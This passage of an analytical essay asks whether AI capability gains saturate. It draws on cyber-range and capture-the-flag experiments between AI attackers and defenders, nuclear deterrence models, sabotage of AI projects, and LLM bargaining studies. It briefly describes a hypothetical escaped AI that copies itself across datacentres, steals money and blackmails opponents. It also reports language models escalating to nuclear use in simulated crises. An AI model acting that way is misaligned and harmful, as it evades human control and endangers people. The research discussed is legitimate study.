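The attacker's investment raises h and also lowers δ, because the attacker directs its effort against whatever defences it meets. If q₀ is 10%, the defender starts with a weight of 9. Suppose its AI multiplies that weight by ten, to 90, which cuts the chance of a breach to 1.1%. If the attacker then halves δ, the weight falls to 49.5 and the chance of a breach rises to 2%, even if the attacks are no stronger than before.

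An attacker facing no AI defence has nothing to wear down, so the defender's first investments raise the attacker's return. Further investment by the defender eventually lowers that return, because attacks become too unlikely to succeed. In Bono's simulations, an attacker that can't easily wear the defence down stops investing once the defence is moderately strong. If wearing it down is easy, both sides settle at a high level of spending. Bono proves that this contest has at most one equilibrium in which both sides invest, provided that AI strengthens attacks with diminishing returns and the defence doesn't erode too quickly. Spending then has a stopping point, as it does with the fixed prizes discussed earlier.

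The model's main result concerns the number of places an attacker can strike. Suppose the defender has a fixed capacity for processing warnings and divides it among N places. Let γ measure how much a warning in one place helps it detect attacks in the others, from 0 for not at all to 1 for fully. At the start of the contest, the effect of one more unit of attack relative to one more unit of defence is proportional to:

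N / [1 + γ(N − 1)]

With 100 places and no shared warnings, a unit of attack is 100 times as effective, relative to a unit of defence, as it would be with one place. With γ at 0.1, it is about 9 times as effective, and with γ at 1, the number of places doesn't affect the ratio. Even modest sharing therefore removes most of the attacker's advantage from having many targets. But these ratios describe only the next unit of investment, and the overall chance of a breach somewhere still rises with the number of places, even when the defender shares every warning. The model is theoretical, and Bono doesn't estimate γ for any real network.

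Bono extends the argument less formally to many defenders who face the same attacker. A defender that strengthens its own protection partly diverts the attacker to others, so it gains more than the defenders do as a group. Sharing warnings protects everyone, but the defender that shares them receives only part of the benefit. Defenders are therefore likely to put too much into their own protection and share too few warnings.

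A defender can avoid having to keep up with an attacker by removing the function the attacker wants to use. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) models attackers and defenders that both improve over time, using illustrative numbers. In the model, detection loses value as the attacker improves, so the defender has to keep improving it. Deleting a dangerous function works against attackers of any capability. For instance, an AI agent that can't move money can't be tricked into moving it. This distinction matters for saturation because detection keeps both sides improving, while removal permanently reduces the return on attacking that function to zero. However, the defender also loses the use of the function.

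### AI attackers against AI defenders

Capture-the-flag contests test security skills by hiding pieces of text, called flags, on computers that contestants try to break into. In the attack-and-defence version, each team also protects its own computer. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) ran 23 such matches between teams of AI agents. Each team had one attacking and one defending agent, all running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, so the teams were equal by design. Both teams received identical computers and had 15 minutes. The defending agents had full control of their own machine, while the attacking agents started with only the address of the other team's. A team could score up to 300 points for flags and up to 200 for keeping its own services running.

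Twelve of the 23 matches were draws, most often at 200 points each with no flag captured. Captured flags decided three of the other 11 matches, and points for keeping services running decided the remaining eight.

The defending agents repaired at least one flaw in 54.3% of cases, while the attacking agents got into the other team's machine in 28.3%. These figures alone don't establish an advantage for defence, because repairing one flaw doesn't keep an attacker out, and a clumsy repair can break the service it is meant to protect. Defenders repaired a flaw and kept everything running in only 23.9% of cases, and in 15.2% they also kept the attackers out. Neither of these last two rates differs significantly from the attackers' 28.3%, although with 46 team results the study could have missed a fairly large difference.

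These draws happened because neither team was good enough to break in within 15 minutes, so more capability could have won many of the matches. Chess engines, by contrast, draw when neither makes a losing mistake. A high share of draws is a sign of saturation only when the players are near the best possible play. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025), which matched a specialised security model against GPT-5 and against Claude Sonnet 4 in 20-minute matches on ten machines, also found close contests but limited performance from every model.

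More capable agents produced more decisive results a few months later. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) ran an AI attacker on simulated networks, first without defenders and then with AI defenders that could strengthen the machines, watch for intruders and respond. The attacker captured between 41% and 100% of its targets without defenders, depending on the network, and between 0% and 55% with them.

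On networks of 6 and 30 machines, the attacker took every flag when nobody was defending and none against the most effective arrangement of defenders. In an exercise modelled on military intelligence, the attacker went from taking all 16 machines to taking none. The defence did less well on a simulated business network, where the attacker took 45% fewer machines and needed three times as long to make progress.

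Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also tested a smaller model, alias2-mini, as both attacker and defender. As an attacker, it captured one of 27 flags on one network and none on MHBench, the set of test networks that included those with 6 and 30 machines. As a defender on MHBench, it prevented as many captures as Claude Opus 4.6 did. This is good evidence of a large advantage for the defender, because a much weaker model held off the attacker and a stronger defender would have gained nothing.

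The result was the opposite on the business network. The smaller model detected the attacker ten times sooner than Opus 4.6 had, but it failed to replace stolen passwords and locked itself out of the system. It lost 11 of 13 machines, as many as the attacker had taken when nobody was defending. A more capable defender made a large difference on this network, so the value of capability depended on how well protected the network already was and how much judgement its defence required.

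Both sets of results probably overstate how well the defenders did, because the researchers measured only what the attacker captured, not whether the defenders kept their services running. In the 15-minute matches, requiring defenders to keep services running had cut their success rate by more than half.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue that contests like these will stay informative as AI improves, since attackers and defenders will improve together. But the contests are informative only while the outcome is in doubt. If the attacker captures either nothing or everything, a small improvement on either side is hard to see.

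### A network with nobody on guard

The best-known security test of late 2026 had no defending agents. In December, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that two OpenAI models had taken over its hardest simulated company network. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026), both succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The testers had switched off the models' safeguards and had not planted any route into the network.

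Zorz (2026) explains in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that AISI's test network had automatic protection on its machines but no security team or AI to respond to an attack. The network was also small, with no cloud services or real users, and a setup error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. AISI had said its earlier test networks lacked active defenders and had no penalty for setting off alerts.

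The test therefore measures attack against a fixed obstacle, like the list of a hundred puzzles. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, extra capability made the difference between failure and a perfect record. GPT-6.2 Astra could not improve on that record, only reach it faster and at lower cost. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. These figures don't measure how much a small improvement would be worth against a defender that was also improving. The experiments with and without AI defenders suggest that adding one can change the outcome completely. The Astra models are much stronger than the attacker in those experiments, but a defender could use a stronger model too.

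A test of human defenders, though only an analogy here, shows how much the response can matter. Starks (2026), in *Water sector passes, government sector fails*, describes simulated attacks by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, on a water facility and a government organisation. The testers got into both. The water facility quickly isolated them and stopped them from going further, while the government organisation failed to act on its own security alerts. Only the water facility had a high value of c, the chance that a defender shuts out an attacker it notices.

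Without that risk, lower costs give an attacker more tries for the same money. At the median costs in AISI's test, $10,000 would pay for 23 runs of GPT-6 Astra or 59 of GPT-6.2 Astra. If each model had a 1% chance per run of getting into a much harder network, and the runs were independent, that budget would give the older model about a 21% chance of getting in and the newer one about 45%. If a defender could shut the attacker out after a failed run, many of the newer model's 59 runs would go unused.

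## Can deterrence make a lead in capability useless?

Deterrence can make a lead in capability nearly useless, as long as the side that is behind could still do unacceptable damage after losing. The leader may be able to win, but the damage it suffered would outweigh what it won, so getting further ahead gains it nothing. That changes once the leader is close to being able to disarm its rival completely, because a little more capability can then be very valuable. Deterrence differs from a defender's advantage, which makes an attack likely to fail, in that it works even when an attack would probably succeed.

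### Secure retaliation

Most of the evidence concerns nuclear-armed states, which are only an analogy for rival AI systems. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) describe a Cold War in which either superpower could expect to be destroyed in return if it attacked the other. This deterrence depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. A state can have that capability with fewer or worse weapons than its rival, as long as enough of them would survive.

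In a November 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy, who wrote an essay on AI and nuclear deterrence with Nikita Lalwani, summarised what the strategist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Robert Jervis called the nuclear revolution. In their view, disputes between nuclear powers depend less on which side is stronger than on which cares more about the outcome and will run a higher risk of nuclear war. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, and the United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times the economic power of North Korea, but neither advantage has let the stronger side dictate terms on matters the weaker one considers vital. A lead may still be useful on lesser matters, where a nuclear threat would be hard to believe.

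### A payoff with a step

Suppose a rival relies on ten hidden submarines, and retaliation by even one of them would cost the leader 9,900. Disarming the rival is worth 100, and leaving it alone is worth nothing. If P is the chance of destroying all ten submarines at once, then:

expected payoff of attacking = 100 × P − 9,900 × (1 − P)

This is positive only if P is above 99%. If the attacks on each submarine succeed or fail independently, the leader needs about a 99.9% chance of destroying each one. Let that chance be 50% at parity, and let each unit of capability gap double the odds of success.

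| Capability gap | Chance of destroying each submarine | Chance of destroying all ten | Value of the leader's position | Value of one more unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.1% | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 97.0% | 73.5% | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 99.8% | 98.1% | 0 | 3 |
| 10 | 99.90% | 99.0% | 3 | 48 |
| 11 | 99.95% | 99.5% | 51 | 24 |
| 12 | 99.98% | 99.8% | 76 | 12 |

The payoff stays flat until the gap reaches about ten units, rises steeply there, and then levels off near 100. A leader five units ahead would win almost three-quarters of the time if it attacked, but deterrence keeps it from attacking, so its lead is worth nothing. The first unit gained at parity is also worth nothing, whereas it would be worth nearly 17 in an ordinary contest for the same prize. Deterrence therefore removes the incentive to make small improvements at parity, where it should be strongest according to the rivalry argument.

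An agent at parity could still try to buy enough units to pass the step. If the rival stands still and each unit costs 5, buying 14 units brings a profit of about 24, but at 7 per unit no number is worth buying. The side that is behind has an equally strong incentive near the step, because if it trails by 11 units, it can make an attack unprofitable by gaining two.

The defender can also add submarines. Doubling the fleet to 20 moves the step one unit further away and requires no better thinking. But the chances of finding each of the original ten submarines may not be independent. If a single breakthrough in detection would expose all ten, and none could be found without it, the leader would need only a 99% chance of making that breakthrough, and the step would be at 6.6 units.

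Strategists disagree about how much a lead is worth if it is too small to prevent nuclear retaliation. Winter-Levy says most academics think that destroying 90% of an enemy's weapons achieves little, because the other 10% would still be devastating. American policymakers have long assumed that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. On that view, a partial lead has some value, which grows with the lead, because a state that can limit the damage to itself can make more believable threats.

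### Could AI bring the step within reach?

Lalwani lists three ways to defeat a second strike. An attacker could destroy all of its rival's weapons at once, disable the networks that carry the order to launch, or intercept the missiles that survive.

Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Seawater blocks radar, the search area covers tens of millions of square miles, and one submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing one is enough to ruin the attack. AI could help by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic detectors and satellites. Sanchez, in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, reviewed quantum sensors, AI, satellites and advanced acoustics. He found a real but incremental improvement only in using AI to process passive sonar, which listens without emitting sound, and saw no meaningful near-term threat to submarines that can survive today. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea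 nuclear forces*, notes that technologies for hunting submarines can also protect them. Winter-Levy reports that Stefanick expects submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years.

Missile launchers carried on trucks are more exposed. Satellites that combine radar with ordinary images make darkness, bad weather and camouflage less protective, according to The Cipher Brief, a security news site. But Fetter and Sankaran (2024) point out in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* that new technologies also offer new ways to deceive an enemy, and some countermeasures need hardly any technology. Lalwani mentions hanging nets over roads and building decoy trucks, and Winter-Levy suggests driving the launchers faster. A state can therefore hide its launchers without matching its rival's AI.

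Missile defence has to work against the weapons that survive a first strike, which may arrive from any direction among cheap decoys. Winter-Levy cites a cost of about $3.5 trillion over 20 years for an American system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. The think tank FPRI (2026) judges that Golden Dome, the American missile-defence programme, would be expensive, brittle and easy to get around. Cutting communications might not prevent retaliation either. British submarines carry sealed letters that may order a nuclear response if the country has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built the Dead Hand system to retaliate automatically if its leaders were killed. An attacker also cannot rehearse the whole operation against real targets, so it would have to trust an untested plan to work almost perfectly.

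The best argument that AI could make a disarming strike possible is about cost. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) argues that such a strike has been too expensive, not physically impossible. He thinks AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s. The leader in AI could then afford dense networks of satellites and underwater drones to track submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. More accurate missiles could also carry much smaller warheads, which would reduce first-strike deaths from millions to tens of thousands and perhaps weaken the taboo against nuclear use.

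In Pimpale's illustration, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor $10 million, so defence is uneconomic until AI lowers the interceptor's price to $100,000. That is a hundredfold fall, whereas the tenfold fall he predicts would only make the two prices equal. Even a tenfold fall looks ambitious given his own figures for two rocket companies, where research and administration account for between 49% and 69% of spending. Eliminating both would cut costs only two- or threefold. Pimpale expects manufacturing and components to get cheaper too, because they include a lot of engineering work. His example is a satellite's star tracker, which can cost over $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand.

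His argument also holds only if one side is far more capable than the other. If both sides' costs fall tenfold, to $1 million for an interceptor and $100,000 for a missile, an interceptor still costs ten times as much as a missile. So even if he is right, equally capable rivals still gain little from more capability.

Parity would not guarantee safety if better technology mainly helped whoever struck first. Each of two equal rivals could then become able to disarm the other, so neither could rely on retaliating. Speed would be extremely valuable because the first to act would win, and fear of being disarmed would give both a reason to act early.

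Rivals also need to know how large the gap is. Winter-Levy says the danger depends on whether one side's AI improves faster than the other side can adapt. A state would notice a rival filling the ocean with sensors, but it might not notice the rival getting much better at analysing data it already collects. A side that suspects a hidden advance has a reason to keep improving even when the true gap is small.

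### Threatening sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a form of deterrence that would apply before any state achieved dominance through AI. They expect that if a state came close, its rivals would sabotage the project, because the rivals would fear either that it would succeed or that the state would lose control of the AI. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) and think it already describes the position of the major powers.

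They describe an escalation ladder that starts with spying and covert tampering, such as corrupting training data. It continues with open cyberattacks on datacentres and their power supplies, then physical attacks, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. They think a state couldn't protect its project by burying the datacentre, because construction could take three to five times as long, total spending could reach several hundred billion dollars, and the site would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff. To keep the arrangement stable, they want states to make the ladder clear, build datacentres far from cities, and allow inspections that distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary commercial services.

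Under such a regime, capability is worth having until it alarms a rival. More of it may then bring an attack, so its return could be negative just before the step. The threat works better against a project that has a long way to go. Suppose each unit of capability in the submarine example costs 5, and sabotage wipes out the project after the leader has paid for it. A leader starting from parity would give up if sabotage succeeded more than about a quarter of the time. A leader starting nine units ahead would have fewer units left to buy, and would give up only if sabotage succeeded more than about four times in five. Pimpale reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason: late sabotage may come after the leader has trained the AI it needs.

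In a post for the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz doubts that sabotage would be so easy. Supporters often cite Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, but it took years to prepare and required detailed intelligence about its target. Gathering that intelligence is harder to automate than writing the code. China has more and better-trained technical staff than Iran, and would have strong reasons to protect its AI. Mateusz also questions whether a state would go through with a major attack, since the United States did not strike the Soviet Union in the 1950s despite its military lead.

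Hendrycks and colleagues have partial answers to these points. They say a state could spy on most AI companies using only an unknown flaw in an iPhone or the messaging program Slack. If hacking failed, it could threaten to attack physically or to target other assets. They add that training runs are unpredictable even without interference, so sabotage could pass for an ordinary failure. That helps the saboteur but weakens the deterrent, because a developer that mistakes sabotage for bad luck will try again. They acknowledge that deterrence requires every side to know that the others are ready to attack.

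Sabotage also requires rivals to detect the project in time, and AI may make that harder. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* reports the analyst Edward Geist's view that AI could act as a "fog of war machine", helping states deceive one another and so preserving nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and colleagues list the same machine among the weapons that might destroy nuclear deterrence. The effect may depend on what states hide, since hiding missile launchers protects their ability to retaliate, while hiding AI projects makes those projects harder to deter by sabotage. Hiding projects would also favour improvements that outsiders can't easily see, such as better algorithms, over new datacentres.

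### Rivals that can copy themselves

An AI system could protect its ability to retaliate by scattering copies of itself. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine an escaped AI that copies itself across many datacentres, steals money to fund larger projects, and blackmails its opponents with hacked cameras and messages. In the submarine example, replacing ten submarines with 1,000 independently hidden copies would move the step from 10 units to nearly 17. If an attacker could exploit a shared flaw to find and disable all the copies together, the step would return to 6.6 units, however many copies there were. Copies therefore make a system much harder to destroy only if they depend on different software and hardware.

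Copies can also make the attacker harder to deter, because an AI system with good backups might lose little when a rival destroys some of its machines. If the attacker would lose 100 to retaliation instead of 9,900, it would attack once its chance of success passed 50%, and the step would be less than four units from parity.

To retaliate, a surviving copy would also need the means to damage something its rival values, such as computing power, money, secrets or the infrastructure that both use. Carrying out a threat against shared infrastructure would hurt the surviving copies too, since they would also need it. What counts as unacceptable damage depends on the rival's goals. An AI system with no interest in its own survival would not fear destruction for its own sake, but it might still fear losing the resources it needs for its goals.

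A threat to retaliate after defeat is hard to believe, because by then retaliation may gain the loser nothing. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, cites experiments by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz in which nuclear threats backed by automated systems could be more credible, because people had less control over whether to carry them out. An AI system might commit itself to retaliating in a similar way, but its rival would have to be able to check that the commitment was real and that the system would not rewrite it after losing.

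### Simulated crises between language models

Payne tested how AI systems handle such threats by having language models play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the other two and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Each turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the other's move. They then announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announced intention. The 30 possible actions ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time, and nuclear-level actions had a 5–15% chance of accidentally becoming more extreme.

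Deterrence mostly failed. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the kind meant for the battlefield, in 95% of games. After a nuclear-level action, which could be a threat or an actual strike, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time. No model chose any of the eight concession options. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and in the other two cases the simulated accidents escalated less extreme choices by GPT-5.2.

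A stronger arsenal did not help a model when its opponents expected restraint. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 had 57% of the nuclear power on average but lost every game against the other two models. This fits Schelling and Jervis's view that resolve matters more than strength. With deadlines, GPT-5.2 became much more aggressive and won 75% of its games.

However, the rules let a side win with less damage than secure retaliation would inflict. The side that chose the more extreme action gained territory, and a large enough lead in territory won the game. Nuclear fighting wore down both sides' forces, but the game counted as mutual destruction only if both chose all-out war in the same turn. A model could therefore use nuclear weapons, suffer retaliation and still win. The games are better evidence of how these models behave when escalation is rewarded than of how they would behave against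 a rival certain to inflict unacceptable damage.

Payne also concludes that conflict can speed up when both sides find each other credible. The main evidence is one game in which two copies of Claude reached nuclear use on the fourth turn and finished on the seventh. Two copies of GPT-5.2 were just as credible to each other, but their game lasted all 40 turns without either going beyond nuclear signalling. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few to establish every finding, and that newer models may behave differently. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so the deadline may not explain all of GPT-5.2's change in behaviour.

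Still, a deadline would weaken deterrence. The leader in the submarine example needed a 99% chance of success because it lost nothing by waiting. If waiting meant a certain loss of 5,000, it would do better to attack with any chance above 49%. It reaches that chance with a lead of less than four units.

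## If rivals bargain instead of fighting, does being smarter still pay?

Being smarter usually still helps, because what a side can demand in a deal depends on what it would get without one. An agent that would probably win a fight can hold out for more than half the prize. The more a fight would destroy, the less that advantage matters in a deal and the more negotiating skill does.

### Why rivals should prefer a deal

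Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, finds war puzzling because both sides lose something by fighting and would do better to agree beforehand on a division that reflects how the war would probably go. In his example, two states dispute $100. Either can start a war, which costs each side $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is therefore worth $30 to each side, and both prefer any division that gives each more than that. The $30 is each side's disagreement point, or what it would get if bargaining failed. Fearon was writing about states, and his historical cases are only analogies for AI systems, but the arithmetic applies to any two rivals who would both lose something by fighting.

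Capability affects the deal through the disagreement point. Let p be an agent's probability of winning and c the share of the prize that fighting would destroy. If the prize is 1, the agent expects p(1 − c) from a fight and its rival expects (1 − p)(1 − c). These add up to 1 − c, so a deal saves c. If the two split the saving equally, the agent gets:

share in a settlement = p(1 − c) + c/2

Garfinkel and Skaperdas give the same formula in their survey of the economics of conflict. Each percentage point added to p raises the agent's share by 1 − c points. The table applies the formula to a prize of 100 and an agent that starts equal to its rival and then gains a one-unit lead in capability, which doubles its odds of winning.

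| Share destroyed by fighting | Expected from a fight at parity | Settlement at parity | Settlement one unit ahead | Value of the unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 66.7 | 16.7 |
| 20% | 40 | 50 | 63.3 | 13.3 |
| 50% | 25 | 50 | 58.3 | 8.3 |
| 90% | 5 | 50 | 51.7 | 1.7 |

If fighting would destroy a fifth of the prize, the return to capability under a settlement is 80% of what it would be in a contest that destroys nothing. If fighting would destroy nine-tenths, the figure is 10%. The return would be just as low if the rivals fought, because the payoff from a fight, p(1 − c), rises with p at the same rate as the settlement does. The return therefore falls as fighting becomes more destructive, whether or not the rivals settle.

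The return doesn't fall at all if fighting leaves the prize intact and costs each side something else, like the $20 in Fearon's example. Let V be the value of the prize, a the agent's cost of fighting and b its rival's. A deal now saves a + b, and an equal split of the saving gives the agent:

pV − a + (a + b)/2 = pV + (b − a)/2

When rivals bargain, capability keeps its full return, and an agent also gains half of any loss it could inflict on its rival. Omohundro (2009), in *Creating a Cooperative Future*, expects AI systems in conflict to inflict such losses by making their own structure so complicated that competitors have to waste resources understanding it. He thinks the waste on all sides would give them a reason to coexist, and that weaker systems could survive beside stronger ones, assuming that hard problems are easier to pose than to solve.

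Both formulas assume that each side would rather fight than walk away with nothing. If fighting would do each of two equal rivals more harm than half the prize is worth, neither could credibly threaten to fight. A small lead would then bring no gain, as when retaliation would make war ruinous.

### Arming for a negotiation

Rivals who expect to settle still have a reason to invest, because greater capability gets them better terms. In the earlier example with a prize of 100 and m = 1, each of two equal rivals spent 25. With the settlement formula, each spends 25 × (1 − c), which is 20 when c is 0.2 and 2.5 when c is 0.9. They would spend the same amounts if they expected to fight.

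Garfinkel and Skaperdas show that expecting a deal can change how much rivals arm when arms use up resources that could have added to the prize. In their model, each side divides its resources between weapons and production, and the two then contest everything they have produced. With m = 1, sides that expect war put half their resources into weapons, however destructive the war would be, because destruction reduces the value of winning and the value of producing in the same proportion.

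If the sides expect to settle and divide the output according to their chances of winning a war, they still put half their resources into weapons. If they instead split equally the output that peace saves, they put about 44% of their resources into weapons when war would destroy a fifth of the output, and 9% when it would destroy nine-tenths. Under this second rule, production keeps its full value, while weapons influence only part of the division.

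Returns to cognition would saturate around parity if two rivals ignored threats entirely and always split the prize equally. A small improvement would earn nothing, and the stronger side would have no reason to fight until p(1 − c) exceeded one half, where p is its chance of winning and c is the share of the prize that fighting destroys. When c is 0.2, that takes a 62.5% chance of winning, or a lead of about 89 Elo points. When c is above 0.5, even certain victory would be worth less than an equal split.

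Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos, in *Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict*, compare several bargaining rules and find that two equal sides both do best under the one that gives threats the least weight. They conclude that norms against threats can have real effects. But a side that pulls ahead would gain by abandoning the norm and demanding more. It will keep to the norm only if it expects to lose more from the norm's collapse than it would gain from a single better deal.

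### Which failures better thinking could prevent

If a deal is always available, there must be some reason why rational rivals would miss it. Fearon considers whether the reason could be that some prizes, such as a throne, can't be divided. He doubts that this explains much, because the sides can usually add payments, take turns or draw lots, as Mafia bosses apparently did with construction contracts. Powell (2006) argues that indivisible prizes are really a commitment problem. A lottery could offer the same odds as a war without the damage, but whoever lost the draw might refuse to hand over the prize.

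Optimism can also prevent a deal. If both states in the $100 example were certain of victory, neither would accept less than $80. Fearon allows that analysts with the same facts might disagree about a war's outcome because wars are complicated, but he attributes such disagreement to limited reasoning. Perfectly rational agents with the same information would reach the same estimate, so greater cognition should remove this obstacle.

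Rivals who can bargain still have reasons to keep secrets. Before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, Russia's leaders thought they could almost certainly win, while Japan's chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian weaknesses and knew more about its own untested army. Japan might have won concessions by sharing what it knew, but Russia had reason to suspect a bluff, and military secrets become less useful once the enemy knows them. An AI system that had found a flaw in its rival's software would be in a similar position, because proving the flaw existed would let the rival repair it.

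Suppose two equal rivals dispute a prize of 100, and one of them makes a single take-it-or-leave-it demand. War would cost that side 10. It would cost the other side either 10 or 40, with equal probability, and only the other side knows which. A demand for 60 is safe because it leaves the rival 40, which is the most it could expect from war. A rival with high costs would also accept a demand for 90, but one with low costs would fight. Demanding 90 brings 65 on average, more than the safe 60, so the best choice carries a 50% risk of war. Asking the rival about its costs wouldn't help, since a rival with high costs would claim to have low ones.

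If the demanding side could work out its rival's costs, it would ask for 60 or 90 depending on those costs, and average 75. The extra 10 comes entirely from avoiding war, and the rival is no worse off. Cognition that uncovers secrets can therefore be valuable even between rivals who never fight. However, a smarter rival may also be better at bluffing.

Commitment problems are harder to solve by thinking, because they can arise even when both sides understand the situation perfectly. Suppose two equal agents share a resource worth 100 a year for six years. A war now would destroy a fifth of it for the whole period and eliminate the loser. Both agents know that from the second year one of them will be strong enough to win a war 90% of the time. By the settlement formula, the weaker agent will then get only 18 a year. Even if it received the full 100 this year, its total would be 190. A war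 now gives it an even chance of winning 80 a year for six years, which is worth 240, so it attacks.

The other agent would willingly promise better terms for later years, but once it was stronger it would have no reason to keep the promise. If both had expected to stay equal, it could have expected 300, so the prospect of becoming more capable has left it 60 worse off. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a LessWrong post that applies Fearon's theory to states, particularly emphasizes such commitment problems as a cause of pre-emptive war.

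### Skill at the negotiating table

So far the two sides have split the saving equally. If one of them is better at negotiating, it may get more. Let s be the fraction of the saving that it obtains:

share in a settlement = p(1 − c) + s × c

Suppose fighting would destroy a fraction c of the prize, which rivals save by bargaining. Adding one percentage point to a system's chance of winning a fight, p, is worth 1 − c percentage points of the prize, and adding one to its share of the saving, s, is worth c. When fighting would destroy nine-tenths of the prize, a point of s is therefore worth nine times as much as a point of p. An AI system in that position would have much more reason to get better at negotiating than at fighting.

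That return has a limit too. In a 1982 model by the economist Ariel Rubinstein, two sides take turns proposing how to divide a sum, and each round of delay reduces its value. What the first side would receive shrinks by a factor δ₁ per round and what the second would receive by δ₂. A perfectly rational proposer offers exactly what its opponent could get by refusing and making the next proposal. Working this out for both sides gives the share of whoever proposes first:

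(1 − δ₂) / (1 − δ₁δ₂)

If both sides' discount factors are 0.9, the side that makes the first offer gets 52.6% and the other accepts at once. The split depends on patience and on who goes first, but not on skill, because both sides bargain perfectly and neither could gain from further thought. A perfect bargainer may still profit from an imperfect opponent, though, as in chess, and current AI agents are far from perfect.

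In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine language models bargain over 50 real products, including electronics, vehicles and houses. Each model played buyer and seller against every other model and against itself. The seller knew the wholesale cost, the buyer had a budget, and they had up to 30 rounds to agree. When DeepSeek-R1, one of the stronger models, bargained with a copy of itself, the buyer got 6.1% off the retail price. Three weaker models gave it discounts of 11–17% when they sold to it and got only 3–5% off when they bought from it.

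The weaker sellers received 7–14% less money than in the match between equals, and the weaker buyers paid 1–2% more. The sellers' profits fell by a larger percentage because they still had to cover the wholesale cost. These averages come from only 39 products and budgets on which every pairing reached a deal, and expensive property dominates the averages.

A capable negotiator has to get good prices and also judge when to stop pushing for better ones. OpenAI's o3 got the best prices as both buyer and seller but closed fewer deals than average, and GPT-4.1 made the largest total profit as a seller.

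In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude models bought and sold real belongings for 69 employees, who were given $100 each. No humans were involved once trading began. In two of the four runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The average price was about $20, so the better model's advantage was 12–13% of the price in either role.

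These two effects nearly cancel. If the buyer and the seller both moved from Haiku to Opus, the price would rise by about 23 cents. A better model therefore benefited its user substantially, but upgrading both sides would barely change prices. Opus may also have picked better opportunities, in which case these results overstate its skill in haggling. People with Haiku had trouble noticing that they were doing worse. Of the 28 who had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku got them. People who can't tell they are losing have less reason to invest in a better negotiator.

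### What happens between equals

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) tested newer models in 9,840 negotiations over a supply contract. The buyer knew whether demand was high or low, and the seller didn't. They alternated offers for up to ten rounds, and both got nothing if they failed to agree. The models couldn't fight, so differences between them reflected negotiating skill and style. The table gives the buyer's share of the gains for each combination of two OpenAI models, one stronger than the other.

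| | GPT-5-mini sells | GPT-5.2 sells |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini buys | 41.9% | 35.2% |
| GPT-5.2 buys | 52.3% | 37.9% |

When both sides started with GPT-5-mini, a buyer that switched to the stronger GPT-5.2 gained 10.4 percentage points, and a seller that switched gained 6.7. If both switched, the advantage disappeared, apart from a four-point shift towards the seller. Matching a rival's upgrade can therefore matter a great deal. A seller still using GPT-5-mini against a GPT-5.2 buyer could raise its share from 47.7% to 62.1% by upgrading too. The experiment tested only two levels of capability, so it can't show whether a small improvement is worth most at parity.

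Models with equal general capability did not negotiate equally well. When the flagship models of three companies bargained with each other, Google's Gemini-3-Pro took about 57% of the gains on average across both roles, GPT-5.2 about 49% and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max about 44%. Gemini tended to open with very ambitious demands, which another Gemini would match but the other two often didn't. Changing its negotiating style might therefore help a model against a particular rival as much as a general improvement in thinking would.

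Patience affected the split more than the choice of models did. Liang and Xu told both agents how quickly each side's gains would shrink with delay. In matches between the two OpenAI models, the buyer's share ranged from about 26% when the buyer's gains shrank faster to about 67% when the seller's did. That gap of about 41 points is wider than the 17 points between the most and least favourable pairings of models.

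Even so, the models used their bargaining power less than theory predicts. Across all nine models bargaining with copies of themselves, buyers got 40% in the first case and 71% in the second, while theory predicted about 13% and 91%. If AI agents similarly underuse a better chance of winning a fight, the settlement formula overstates what they currently gain from capability.

### Agreeing on prices without talking

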